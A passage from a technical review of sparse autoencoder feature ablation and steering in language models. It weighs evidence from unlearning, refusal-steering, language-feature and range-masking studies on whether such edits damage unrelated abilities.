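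Some of the forgetting may also have come from general disruption to the model. In another test, the researchers used the biology features only to choose which tokens to intervene on, then clamped randomly chosen features at those tokens. This removed less knowledge and increased loss more in Gemma 2 2B, but it removed knowledge just as well in Gemma 2B, so the size of the change to the activations may have mattered more than its direction in that model. A follow-up, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), reports that a modified clamping procedure preserves more harmless knowledge.

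### A Harry Potter feature in three layers

A project for an introductory course on AI safety tested ablation itself on Gemma 2 2B. Its authors looked through Google's public SAEs and picked by hand one feature related to Harry Potter in each of layers 3, 20 and 25. The automatic description of the layer 3 feature was about Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, but the feature also fired strongly on "potter". They ablated one feature at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's completions for familiarity with the books, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured the loss per token on four kinds of text, one of them the Pile, a large mixed collection:

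| Model | Familiarity | Wikipedia | Web text | The Pile | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.177 | 2.55 | 2.44 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Layer 3 feature ablated | 0.010 | 3.19 | 2.93 | 2.54 | 1.42 |
| Layer 20 feature ablated | 0.008 | 3.59 | 2.88 | 2.42 | 1.37 |
| Layer 25 feature ablated | 0.012 | 3.22 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 1.39 |

Familiarity fell by about 95% in each case. Perplexity on web text rose by 39% to 63%, which is very large general damage from ablating a single feature. Taken at face value, this would be some of the best evidence for the commenter's claim.

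The results for code suggest that something else caused most of the damage. Layer 25 is the last layer, with no attention heads after it, so if the error term is kept, ablating a feature there can affect only the predictions made at tokens where it fires. Even if the Harry Potter feature fired on 1% of code tokens, which would be surprising, ablation would have to raise the loss on those tokens by an average of 29 to raise the overall average by 0.29. An increase of 29 means the correct next token becomes about four trillion times less likely.

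A more likely cause is the SAE's reconstruction error. The project attached an SAE to the model, did not mention adding the error term back, and reported no results for the model with the SAE attached but nothing ablated. When Farrell and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on an SAE's reconstruction without the error term, the loss on web text rose by 0.86, more than in any of the three ablated models here. Without a baseline for the SAE alone, we can't tell how much of the general damage, or even of the forgetting, came from ablating the features.

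The comparison between layers has the same problem. The paper concludes that ablation does more general damage in earlier layers, and it did the most damage in layer 3 on web text, the Pile and code. But on Wikipedia it did the most damage in layer 20, and the SAEs for the three layers may differ in how well they reconstruct the model's activations.

### Amplifying a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer, and looked at which features fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Amplifying one of these, feature 22373, increased refusals most consistently. They clamped this feature to 10 or 12, kept the error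 term, and tested the model on MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

| Measure | Unedited | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
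| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal rates in the table are for Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. The researchers found no refusals on any of the three benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the lower benchmark scores. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics, and the model became much more likely to choose option C. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern when the researchers clamped a refusal feature to 2.5. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

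O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general abilities. Their results show that amplifying a refusal feature disrupts unrelated computations, but not that those computations use the feature's weak activations. Amplification adds a signal instead of removing one, so the benchmark scores could have fallen even if the feature never fired on any of the questions.

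Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which is unrelated to refusal, sometimes reduced accuracy even more than steering the refusal feature did, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers concluded that the problem lies with feature steering in general. Testing a random vector of the same length would help show how much of the damage any equally large change to the activations would cause.

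Side effects also vary from feature to feature. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added one unit of a feature's direction at the last token of a passage, for 300 features in each of four models. Some features disturbed later features and the model's output more broadly than others, and Duan could partly predict which ones from measurements made beforehand. The best predictor in GPT-2 small was how crowded a feature was by others with similar directions, but other measurements worked better in the other models. These tests did not measure abilities, but they are a reason not to generalise from a single refusal or biology feature.

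### Edits with narrow effects

Ablating some features, including those for particular languages, has much narrower effects. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, they found the two features whose average activation was highest relative to their average in nine other languages. They deleted those features' directions from the residual stream at one layer and measured the loss on text in each language.

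The loss rose far more in the target language than in the others. Deleting a direction removes more than ablating the feature would, so this is a demanding test. If the other languages had depended heavily on what was removed, their loss should have risen too.

One exception was that deleting the French features hurt Spanish in several layers. In six of those layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. It was therefore strongly active in both languages, so weak activations aren't needed to explain the damage to Spanish. Japanese was almost unaffected in every layer.

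*LangFIR* (2026) reports similar results for Llama 3.1 8B with a different way of choosing the features. The exception was English, where ablating the two features barely changed the loss even on English text, perhaps because many features carry information about English. As with the bat question, the edit had few side effects but also hardly any intended effect. Edits across more layers can do broader damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing language features in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B could disrupt the model's performance on a test of pronoun resolution across languages.

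The most unusual case of a narrow effect comes from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked it practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding the direction of an unrelated feature at every token. This pushed the model off topic, but in 7.4% of responses it broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. Using an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire, the researchers found 26 features that responded differently depending on whether the answer matched the question, and set all 26 to zero.

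| Measure | No ablation | 26 features ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a new attempt | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Responses with a new attempt that improved | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Average score of the first attempt (0–100) | 26.3 | 27.4 |

Ablating the chosen features made the model correct itself less often but did not make its first answers worse. Ablating 26 random features with similar activation frequency and strength did not reduce self-correction, so the effect was specific to the chosen features. On 20 new questions from other subjects, ablating the chosen features also reduced successful self-correction, by 30% to 45%.

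The first-attempt score is a weak test of whether other abilities survived. The researchers set the strength of the added direction so that first attempts would score about 30, compared with about 90 for normal answers. An ablation that slightly weakened the model's knowledge of probability might not lower the score of an answer that was already off topic. Running the ablated model on ordinary benchmarks, without the added direction, would be a better test.

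### One feature against many

Delisle and Tan provide the broadest figures for ablating a single feature. They ablated the 50 highest-ranked features in each of nine models, one at a time. The average rise in loss ranged from 0.016 per token in Gemma 2 2B to 0.11 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is an increase in perplexity of about 2% to 12%. When they excluded the few features tied to unusually large values in the models' activations, the range fell to 0.005–0.025, or about 0.5% to 2.5% in perplexity.

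These features were selected for their importance, so ablating a typical feature should raise the loss less. The figures also include damage to text that fits the features' names, so they overstate the damage to unrelated text. But small increases can add up. If ablating each of 50 features in Gemma 2 2B raised the loss by 0.016 and the effects were additive, the loss would rise by 0.8, more than doubling the perplexity.

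The effects of ablating several features do not always add. When Deng and colleagues deleted the top two French features together, the loss on French rose in some layers by much more than the sum of the rises from deleting each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect was about equal to the sum. Editing several related features together may therefore improve the ratio of intended to unintended damage, at least when each feature partly compensates for the loss of the others.

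A set of features can also be vital to one task and matter little to most others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes ablating nine features that a model uses to work out a task from examples in its prompt. The ablation kept the error term and edited only the last token of the prompt, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This comparison is close to the control needed to test the commenter's claim, and it suggests that removing a few active features does little harm unless the task depends on them.

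The loss on other tasks becomes substantial when hundreds of features are ablated. Li and Subramani, whose tests of attention heads and MLP blocks found little specificity, repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. For each of six tasks, they selected the features that were among the most influential on at least half of the examples. They kept the error terms and ablated the selected features together, an average of 226 per task, or about nine in each of the model's 26 layers.

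Four of the tasks gave clear results: two-digit addition, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. Ablating the features selected for a task removed between 55% and 100% of the model's original accuracy on that task. Ablating the features selected for a different task removed 26% to 31% on average. The features were therefore fairly specific to their tasks, about as specific as individual neurons, but ablating them still did large damage to other tasks.

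The published figures imply that ablating a same-sized random set of features removed at least 25% of the model's accuracy on addition, so the features selected for other tasks hurt addition only slightly more than random ones, if at all. On the other three tasks, ablating a random set removed at most about 15% of the model's accuracy, so the features selected for other tasks did more damage than random ones. But all three are multiple-choice tests, two of them from the same benchmark, and features that help a model choose a lettered option could be strongly active in all of them.

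Ablating even a large set of features can be harmless if the model has other ways to do the task. In a fifth task, the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence had received something. Ablating the 256 features that were influential across examples left its accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top tenth of the features for each sentence, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20. The number of features ablated therefore matters less than whether they include the ones the model needs for a given sentence.

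Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, provide a different measure of the price of editing many features. They fine-tuned four small models on facts about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time by weakening 50 to 500 features. They multiplied the activation of the feature most specific to that author by about 0.02, and weakened the others less. Then they divided the rise in loss on the chosen author by the rise on the authors that the model was supposed to remember:

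| Model | Ratio with about 4,000 features in the SAE | Ratio with about 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 |

A ratio of 1.1 means the edit hurt the other authors almost as much as the chosen one, while a ratio of 6.1 means it hurt them about a sixth as much. The ratios don't show how large the damage was, and part of it may be reconstruction error, since the edited reconstruction replaced the model's activity. But how much forgetting one author hurts the others clearly depends on the SAE as well as the edit.

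Hatua and colleagues also measured how many of the features most specific to an author were active on both that author and the others. They counted a feature as active if its average activation was above a negligible level, so one that fired only weakly on the other authors still counted as shared. In the three larger models, bigger SAEs generally had less overlap and better ratios. But when the Llama SAE grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 features, the overlap rose from 91% to 95% while the ratio improved from 3.1 to 4.4. Nearly all the features most specific to an author also fired on other authors, yet weakening them did several times more damage to the intended target than to the others.

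## Does sparing the other activations prevent the loss?

If ablation does harm by removing a feature's off-concept activations, an edit that keeps them should avoid most of that harm. The closest existing tests compare ordinary ablation with edits that change a unit only when its activation is typical of the target concept. These partial edits raise perplexity far less. But they also remove less, and smaller edits usually do less harm whichever activations they spare.

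### Edits confined to a band

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, introduced the basic method. They record a unit's activation f on examples labelled with the target concept, such as news stories labelled "sports", and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The typical band is

μ − 2.5σ ≤ f ≤ μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the band covers about 98.8% of them. In a test on GPT-2, widening the band beyond 2.4 standard deviations did almost no further damage to the target concept, but widening it beyond 2.7 did more damage to other concepts.

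Range masking sets an activation to zero if it falls inside the band and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Adaptive dampening uses the same band but removes less of an activation the further it lies from the mean:

f′ = 0.5 × (|f − μ| / 2.5σ) × f

An activation at the mean becomes zero, and one at either edge of the band loses half its strength.

Fereidouni and colleagues proposed a third method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. It takes into account how often other concepts produce the same activation. If p(f | c) is the probability density of activation f on examples of concept c, the probability that f came from the target concept is

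π(f) = p(f | target) / Σ_c p(f | c)

The sum covers all the concepts in the dataset, each with the same prior probability. APP replaces f with (1 − π(f))f inside the band and leaves it unchanged outside.

Suppose a feature's activations have a mean of 6 on the target concept and 3 on one other concept, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The target's band then runs from 3.5 to 8.5, and the methods give these results:

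| Original activation | Ablation | Range masking | Adaptive dampening | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

APP keeps most of the activation at 4 because the other concept produces that value more often than the target does. All three partial methods spare the weak activation at 0.4, but they also spare the very strong one at 10, so they test whether activations outside the band matter in general, not weak ones specifically.

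### Neurons in Llama 3.2

Haider and colleagues ran most of their experiments on neurons, by which they mean the individual numbers in a model's activity vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, they used AG News, a collection of stories about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. For each class, they selected the 30% of neurons with the highest average activation, ignoring its sign. They then compared zeroing those neurons completely, which they call neuron masking and others call full masking, with range masking:

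| Measure | Unedited | Full masking | Range masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on the target class (points) | – | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Accuracy lost on the other classes (points) | – | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 7.0 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 53% | 51.0% | 53.3% |

The two edits damaged the target class equally, but full masking raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.60 per token, while range masking raised it by only 0.14. Sparing the activations outside the band thus prevented more than three quarters of the increase.

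The MMLU result is weaker evidence. The reported changes for individual classes are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. On a test of that size, the difference between 51.0% and 53.3% is about five answers.

Range masking still lowered accuracy on the other classes by 48 points, probably because the activation ranges of different classes overlap. In more than half of the comparisons between two AG News classes, the two classes' activations on a neuron overlapped by over 50%.

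We also can't assume that SAE features would behave the way neurons do. A neuron's value can be negative and is rarely exactly zero, so a neuron has no clear "off" state. Its main concept also doesn't have to lie at the top of its range. For one neuron, stories near the middle of the science and technology band were about microprocessors, while those near the upper edge also involved business, such as a pricing plan for Wi-Fi access. For this neuron, range masking spares some strong activations that are associated with a different subject.

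### How separable are a feature's activations?

A band can isolate a concept only if other concepts produce different activations. Fereidouni and colleagues measured this with a concept separability score. For each unit, they compare the distribution of its activations on each of k concepts, p_c, with the average of those distributions, M. With H for entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the unit's score is

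D = √[(H(M) − (1/k) Σ_c H(p_c)) / log₂ k]

The score is 0 if all the concepts produce the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. A unit that activates for only one concept also scores 1. A layer's score is the average over its units.

If two concepts each produce activations spread evenly over a range of the same width, the squared score is the share of each range that lies outside the other. In that case, a score of 0.37 means that about 87% of each range overlaps with the other, and a score of 0.71 means that half does.

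These are close to the AG News scores in Gemma 2 2B of 0.366 for the model's own neurons and 0.709 for an SAE with about 65,000 features, 93 of them active on average. AG News has four classes with less regular distributions, so the overlaps are only a rough guide. SAE features scored higher than neurons on all five datasets, but some of the improvement may come from features that activate for only one class and automatically score 1. Such features are useful for removing a concept, but doing so doesn't require distinguishing their weak activations from their strong ones.

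Across the study's two models, edits were more selective when separability was higher. Selectivity is the accuracy lost on the target class minus the average accuracy lost on the other classes. Its correlation with separability was 0.77 for the average of the partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. Full masking ignores activation strength, so much of this relationship must have a cause other than sparing weaker activations, such as some features responding to fewer classes.

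### Range masking on SAE features

Fereidouni and colleagues tested four public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on five classification datasets. They excluded features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples. They then applied each of full masking, range masking and adaptive dampening to the 20% or 30% of features with the highest activation, depending on the dataset.

They also tested AURA, an existing method that scales down each feature according to how well its activation distinguishes the target concept from the others. AURA uses a single factor per feature, so it reduces weak and strong activations by the same proportion. Both AURA and APP can edit any feature that passes the 10% test.

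For AG News and the SAE described above, the average results were:

| Edit | Accuracy lost on the target class (points) | Accuracy lost on other classes (points) | Change in probability of the correct label, other classes | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 67.4 | 7.1 | −0.428 | 4.76 |
| Range masking | 67.2 | 8.5 | −0.309 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive dampening | 66.9 | 7.7 | −0.217 | 0.36 |
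| AURA | 59.3 | 1.5 | −0.044 | 0.59 |
| APP | 62.4 | 2.2 | +0.031 | 0.23 |

Range masking damaged the target class almost as much as full masking but raised perplexity only about a ninth as much. APP raised perplexity even less, though it also damaged the target class slightly less. The perplexity baseline is the same in every row, so reconstruction error cannot explain the difference between full and range masking.

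*Neurons Speak in Ranges* has an appendix with similar results for DBpedia, a dataset of short descriptions in 14 categories, such as companies and artists. Haider and colleagues edited an average of 81 features per category in a smaller SAE, and perplexity rose by 9.51 under full masking and 0.96 under range masking. In a larger SAE, with 59 features edited, the increases were 6.20 and 0.34. The two papers share three authors, and the same perplexity figures appear in both, so this is not independent confirmation.

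### Less damage but no more selectivity

Despite its lower perplexity, range masking sometimes reduced accuracy on the other classes more than full masking did. The difference was slight on AG News. On DBpedia, with the same SAE, accuracy on the other classes fell 15.9 points under range masking and 13.8 under full masking.

These were the only two exceptions among 20 comparisons on SAE features in Gemma. Both gaps are small, and the published figures come from one run, although Fereidouni and colleagues report identical outcomes from repeating some of the experiments. Much of the damage also doesn't show up in accuracy. On AG News, full masking lowered the probability of the correct label by almost as much for the other classes (0.428) as for the target class (0.434), but usually left the correct label ranked first. Range masking was more selective in all 20 comparisons when selectivity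 was measured by probability instead of accuracy.

Range masking had less of an advantage on Gemma's own neurons. Measured by accuracy, it was slightly less selective on three of the five datasets, although it cut the rise in perplexity by over 90% on all three. On AG News, for example, perplexity rose by 1.03 instead of 16.9. An edit can therefore do far less damage to the model's predictions on general text without becoming better at separating one class from another.

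In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, range masking of SAE features was as selective as full masking, measured by accuracy on DBpedia and on a dataset of emotions. Range masking also protected general text less well in this model. When the target was a part of speech, such as nouns, perplexity rose by 15.4 under range masking and by 23.1 under full masking.

Other classes in the same dataset are also a limited test of unrelated abilities because, as with the multiple-choice tests described earlier, the same features could be strongly active whatever the answer. In the part-of-speech task in Gemma, full masking lowered accuracy on the target class and on the other classes by exactly the same amount, about 68 points in the SAE used for the table above. Range masking still lowered accuracy on the other classes by 62 points. Perplexity is a broader measure, but it does not show which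 predictions got worse or how strongly the edited features fired there.

### The band may not separate weak activations from strong ones

The activations outside the band need not be weak. Fereidouni and colleagues plot one SAE feature whose activations on AG News range from roughly 400 to 560, and another whose activations range from 15 to 45. Suppose the first feature fires at 350 on a sentence from Wikipedia. If the lower edge of its band is 400, range masking leaves this activation alone, while full masking subtracts 350 units. The two methods could therefore differ greatly in their effect on perplexity even if no weak activations are involved.

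The band can also include the very activations that the test is supposed to spare. Haider and colleagues define the mean and standard deviation over all examples of a concept, which for an SAE feature would include examples where its activation is zero. If a feature fires at strength a on a share p of the examples and is inactive on the rest, the band is

pa ± 2.5a√(p(1 − p))

The band's lower edge is above zero only if the feature fires on more than about 86% of the examples. If the feature fires on half of them, the band runs from −0.75a to 1.75a, so range masking removes every weak activation and spares only unusually strong ones. If it fires on 10%, the upper edge is 0.85a, so range masking removes weaker activations but spares those at the feature's usual strength.

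Real features fire at varying strengths, and those with the highest average activation probably fire on most examples of the concept. So the problem may affect only some of the edited features. But without knowing the lower edge of each band, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from sparing weak activations.

The test is also limited because Fereidouni and colleagues edited the activity after Gemma's last transformer block, just before the model converts it into scores for the next token. No attention heads or MLP blocks follow, so the edit can't disrupt computation in a later layer. It can show that an activation contributes directly to a prediction, but not whether "other computations" use that activation, which was the LessWrong commenter's concern.

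### Conditional clamping

Some methods for removing dangerous knowledge also edit features only under certain conditions. Farrell and colleagues clamped their chosen features whenever they fired, however weakly. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty and colleagues tested two variations of this method in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 7.

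The first, Clamp Prime, was meant to raise the threshold slightly above zero. But the published settings for the best version use the ordinary clamp, which sets each of five features to −300 whenever its activation is above zero. The second, Refusal Clamp, monitors ten features, most of them related to disease. If any exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, associated with refusals, to −500.

The researchers measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and on 725 MMLU questions in the four subjects that Farrell and colleagues had used. They compared their methods with RMU, the fine-tuning method described earlier:

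| Edit | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both methods brought WMDP accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 4 points. But this is little evidence for sparing weak activations, because a threshold of 0.05 spares only the very weakest ones. The feature in the earlier example, which fires at 8 on its concept and at 0.4 on a recipe, would exceed the threshold both times, and the refusal feature would be set to −500 in both cases.

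The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because Refusal Clamp and Clamp Prime differ in the number of features they monitor, the feature they edit and the value they set. Refusal Clamp also lowered MMLU scores more than Clamp Prime did. A fair test would run the same edit with thresholds of 0, 0.05 and, say, half of each feature's maximum activation.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes a method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, that decides whether to intervene on a passage based on the share of its tokens on which at least one of the selected features is active. Any activation above zero counts. With 10 to 20 features, accuracy on the tested MMLU questions stayed above 99% even at high clamp strengths. The method leaves unrelated passages unedited, so it preserves strong off-concept activations in them as well as weak ones.

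*SAeUron* (2025) removes a concept from an image generator by changing a selected feature only when its activation exceeds its average on a validation dataset. This leaves weak activations unchanged and makes strong ones negative. One could test the commenter's claim by applying this rule to a language model and comparing it with the same edit applied to every activation. The two edits would differ only in the activations below the average, so this comparison would match the claim much more closely than one based on a band.

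### Is the smaller edit enough to explain the result?

When range masking and full masking target the same features, range masking zeroes only some of the activations that full masking zeroes. On text unrelated to the target concept, it may remove much less activation. This difference alone could explain why range masking does less harm.

Experiments on single features confirm that size matters. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes 303 ablations of features from a TopK SAE for Pythia-410M. The researchers measured how much each ablation changed the next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rank correlation between this change and the feature's activation was 0.896. It rose to 0.997 for the prediction

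½ΔhᵀGΔh

where Δh is the shift in the activity vector, and the matrix G measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to shifts in different directions. Like the earlier estimate for ordinary text, this prediction grows with the square of the shift.

On AG News, range masking reduced the rise in perplexity by 89%. If this rise also grew with the square of the shift, any edit about a third as large as full masking should give the same reduction, even if it spared no particular kind of activation. But large edits may not follow this rule. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that ablating 800 or 1,600 SAE features left the output of Gemma 2 9B coherent, but ablating 3,200 made much of it incoherent. Near the point where output becomes incoherent, making an edit even modestly smaller could prevent most of the damage.

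Haider and colleagues report one result that counts against explaining the damage simply by the size of the edit. When they halved the activations of the selected neurons in Llama on DBpedia, perplexity rose by 2.9 to 3.7, depending on the category. It rose by an average of 5.2 when they zeroed the neurons, and by 0.9 under range masking. Halving therefore did much more damage than range masking. But range masking may have removed far less than half of the activation on Wikipedia text, and the paper does not give the size of the edits there.

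AURA provides evidence in the other direction. It reduces all of a feature's activations by the same proportion, so it doesn't spare the weak ones. Yet on SAE features in Gemma, it was more selective by accuracy than range masking in 18 of the 20 comparisons and raised perplexity less in 12 of them. AURA also chooses its features differently and uses information about the other classes, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it shows that an edit can avoid most of the damage from full masking without treating weak activations differently from strong ones.

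Neither Haider and colleagues nor Fereidouni and colleagues report a control that matches the total size of a partial edit. Some studies that compare different features do include such a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, described earlier, compares the selected features with similarly active ones. Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by more than the control would explain.

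Ablating two sets of features that match in number and strength can still produce edits of different sizes, because feature directions can reinforce or partly cancel one another. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a stricter control. The researchers calculate the length of the vector that the original ablation would subtract, then add other features to a comparison set in random order until their combined vector has nearly the same length.

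*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies a similar idea to features associated with a single token in Gemma 2 2B. As controls for each feature, the researchers ablated other features of similar strength at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features lowered the scores of their tokens, while ablating the controls had almost no effect. The difference was smaller but still clear in the quarter of cases with the weakest activations. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that ablating the single-token feature always lowered the score more, the difference was 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest.

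So size is not the only thing that matters, even for relatively small activations. But these cases compare one feature with another on a token that the first feature is known to represent. They do not compare activations inside and outside a feature's band, or measure effects on unrelated text.

A test could compare range masking with a uniform edit of the same size to the same features. For example, if the squared lengths of the shifts on a sample of Wikipedia text add up to 900 under full masking and 100 under range masking, subtracting a third of every selected activation would also give a total of 100. If this uniform edit raised perplexity as much as range masking did, the size of the edit would be enough to explain range masking's benefit. If it raised perplexity more, the activations outside the band would matter more than their size suggests. To test the commenter's claim specifically,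 the experiment would have to spare only activations below the band, edit one feature at a time, and do so early enough in the model for later layers to use what remains.

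## What else could explain the loss?

Ablating a feature can make a model worse at unrelated tasks even if the feature's weak activations do nothing useful. The damage may come from its strong activations, for example, or from a flaw in the SAE or the edit. Later layers may also make up for a missing feature, so a model may depend on the feature even if ablating it causes only a small loss.

### Strong activations on the unrelated task

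Ablating a feature that fires strongly on two unrelated subjects, like the earlier example of code errors and Portuguese verbs, can harm both. Removing strong activations could also cause the loss when the feature's name is accurate, for example if a question about product liability depended on a bug in a car's software. In both cases, the feature would fire strongly on the questions the model now gets wrong.

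Some features have no fixed subject. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of features in Gemma 2 2B with nearly opposite directions. In one passage, one feature of a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two features seemed to track healthcare and a press conference.

The researchers pushed the model towards one feature or the other and had a language model judge which feature's subject the continuation matched. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A name based on a few texts would not predict what ablating such a feature does in other texts. The researchers could not rule out that each feature represents one general property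 that is hard to describe.

### Features that fire on much of the text

Sun and colleagues call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or document. Others, in the last layer, promote or suppress next tokens that start with a certain letter. Ablating such a feature could harm performance on almost any text, whether the feature's activations are weak or strong.

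One experiment suggests that dense features come from the model's own activity rather than being a by-product of SAE training. The researchers removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activity and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than one trained after they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features.

One pair of dense features closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The direction they share has little direct effect on any logit, but it adds to the length of the activation vector, and the model divides that vector by its length before computing the logits. Suppose a vector has 6 units along this direction and 8 at right angles to it, for a length of 10. Division shrinks the 8 units to 0.8. Removing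 the 6 units reduces the length to 8, so the same part becomes 1.0. Every logit then grows by 25%, and the model becomes more confident, whatever the text is about.

Removing this direction lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the divisor fixed. But they explained fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

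The number of features active per token also matters. Gao and colleagues found many dense features in SAEs for GPT-2 small that kept 512 features active per token in a 768-dimensional space. Ablating a feature in these SAEs no longer affected only a few outputs.

Dense signals may also be spread over many features that look sparse. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added a channel of 24 directions alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so that the SAE did not have to represent whatever the channel absorbed. This cut the number of dense features by up to 84%. The researchers then compared several ablations:

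| What they removed | Cross-entropy, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| What the channel had absorbed | 7.5 |
| The 24 directions in which activity varies most | 2.8 |
| The 787 sparse features most aligned with the channel | 2.9 |

Removing what the channel had absorbed also reduced accuracy at classifying MMLU questions by topic from 98.7% to chance. Ablating 2,048 features aligned with the topics barely changed that accuracy.

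The model clearly depends on this component, but we can infer little about how from the size of the loss. If the loss started near 3, as is usual for this model on Wikipedia text, it ended above 22. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. The edited model therefore did worse than even guessing because it was confidently wrong.

If the loss comes from removing a general signal, ablation should hurt the model on most kinds of text, and the feature's strong activations should fit its name hardly better than its weak ones do. The commenter's claim is about features whose strong activations do fit their names. Measuring how often a feature fires is a quick first check for a general signal.

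### Very large activations along one direction

A few values in a model's activity can be far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. As a result, most of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance there.

An SAE can represent PC1 with one feature, or with several whose other components cancel. Suppose v is PC1 and u is a direction perpendicular to it. If one feature has the direction 0.5v + 0.87u, another has 0.5v − 0.87u, and both fire at 100, they add up to 100v. Ablating the first subtracts 50v + 87u, so later layers receive 87 units less along u, even if the two features included u only as part of representing v.

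Delisle and Tan tested this on the top 50 features from their earlier single-feature ablations. They removed each feature's whole contribution, then only the part along PC1, then only the part at right angles to it. The table shows the average rise in loss, in nats per prediction. The last column covers the 50 most important features left after excluding those partly aligned with PC1.

| Model | Whole feature | Part along PC1 | Part at right angles | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features |
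|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.097 | 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.069 | −0.001 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.006 | 0.101 | 0.018 |
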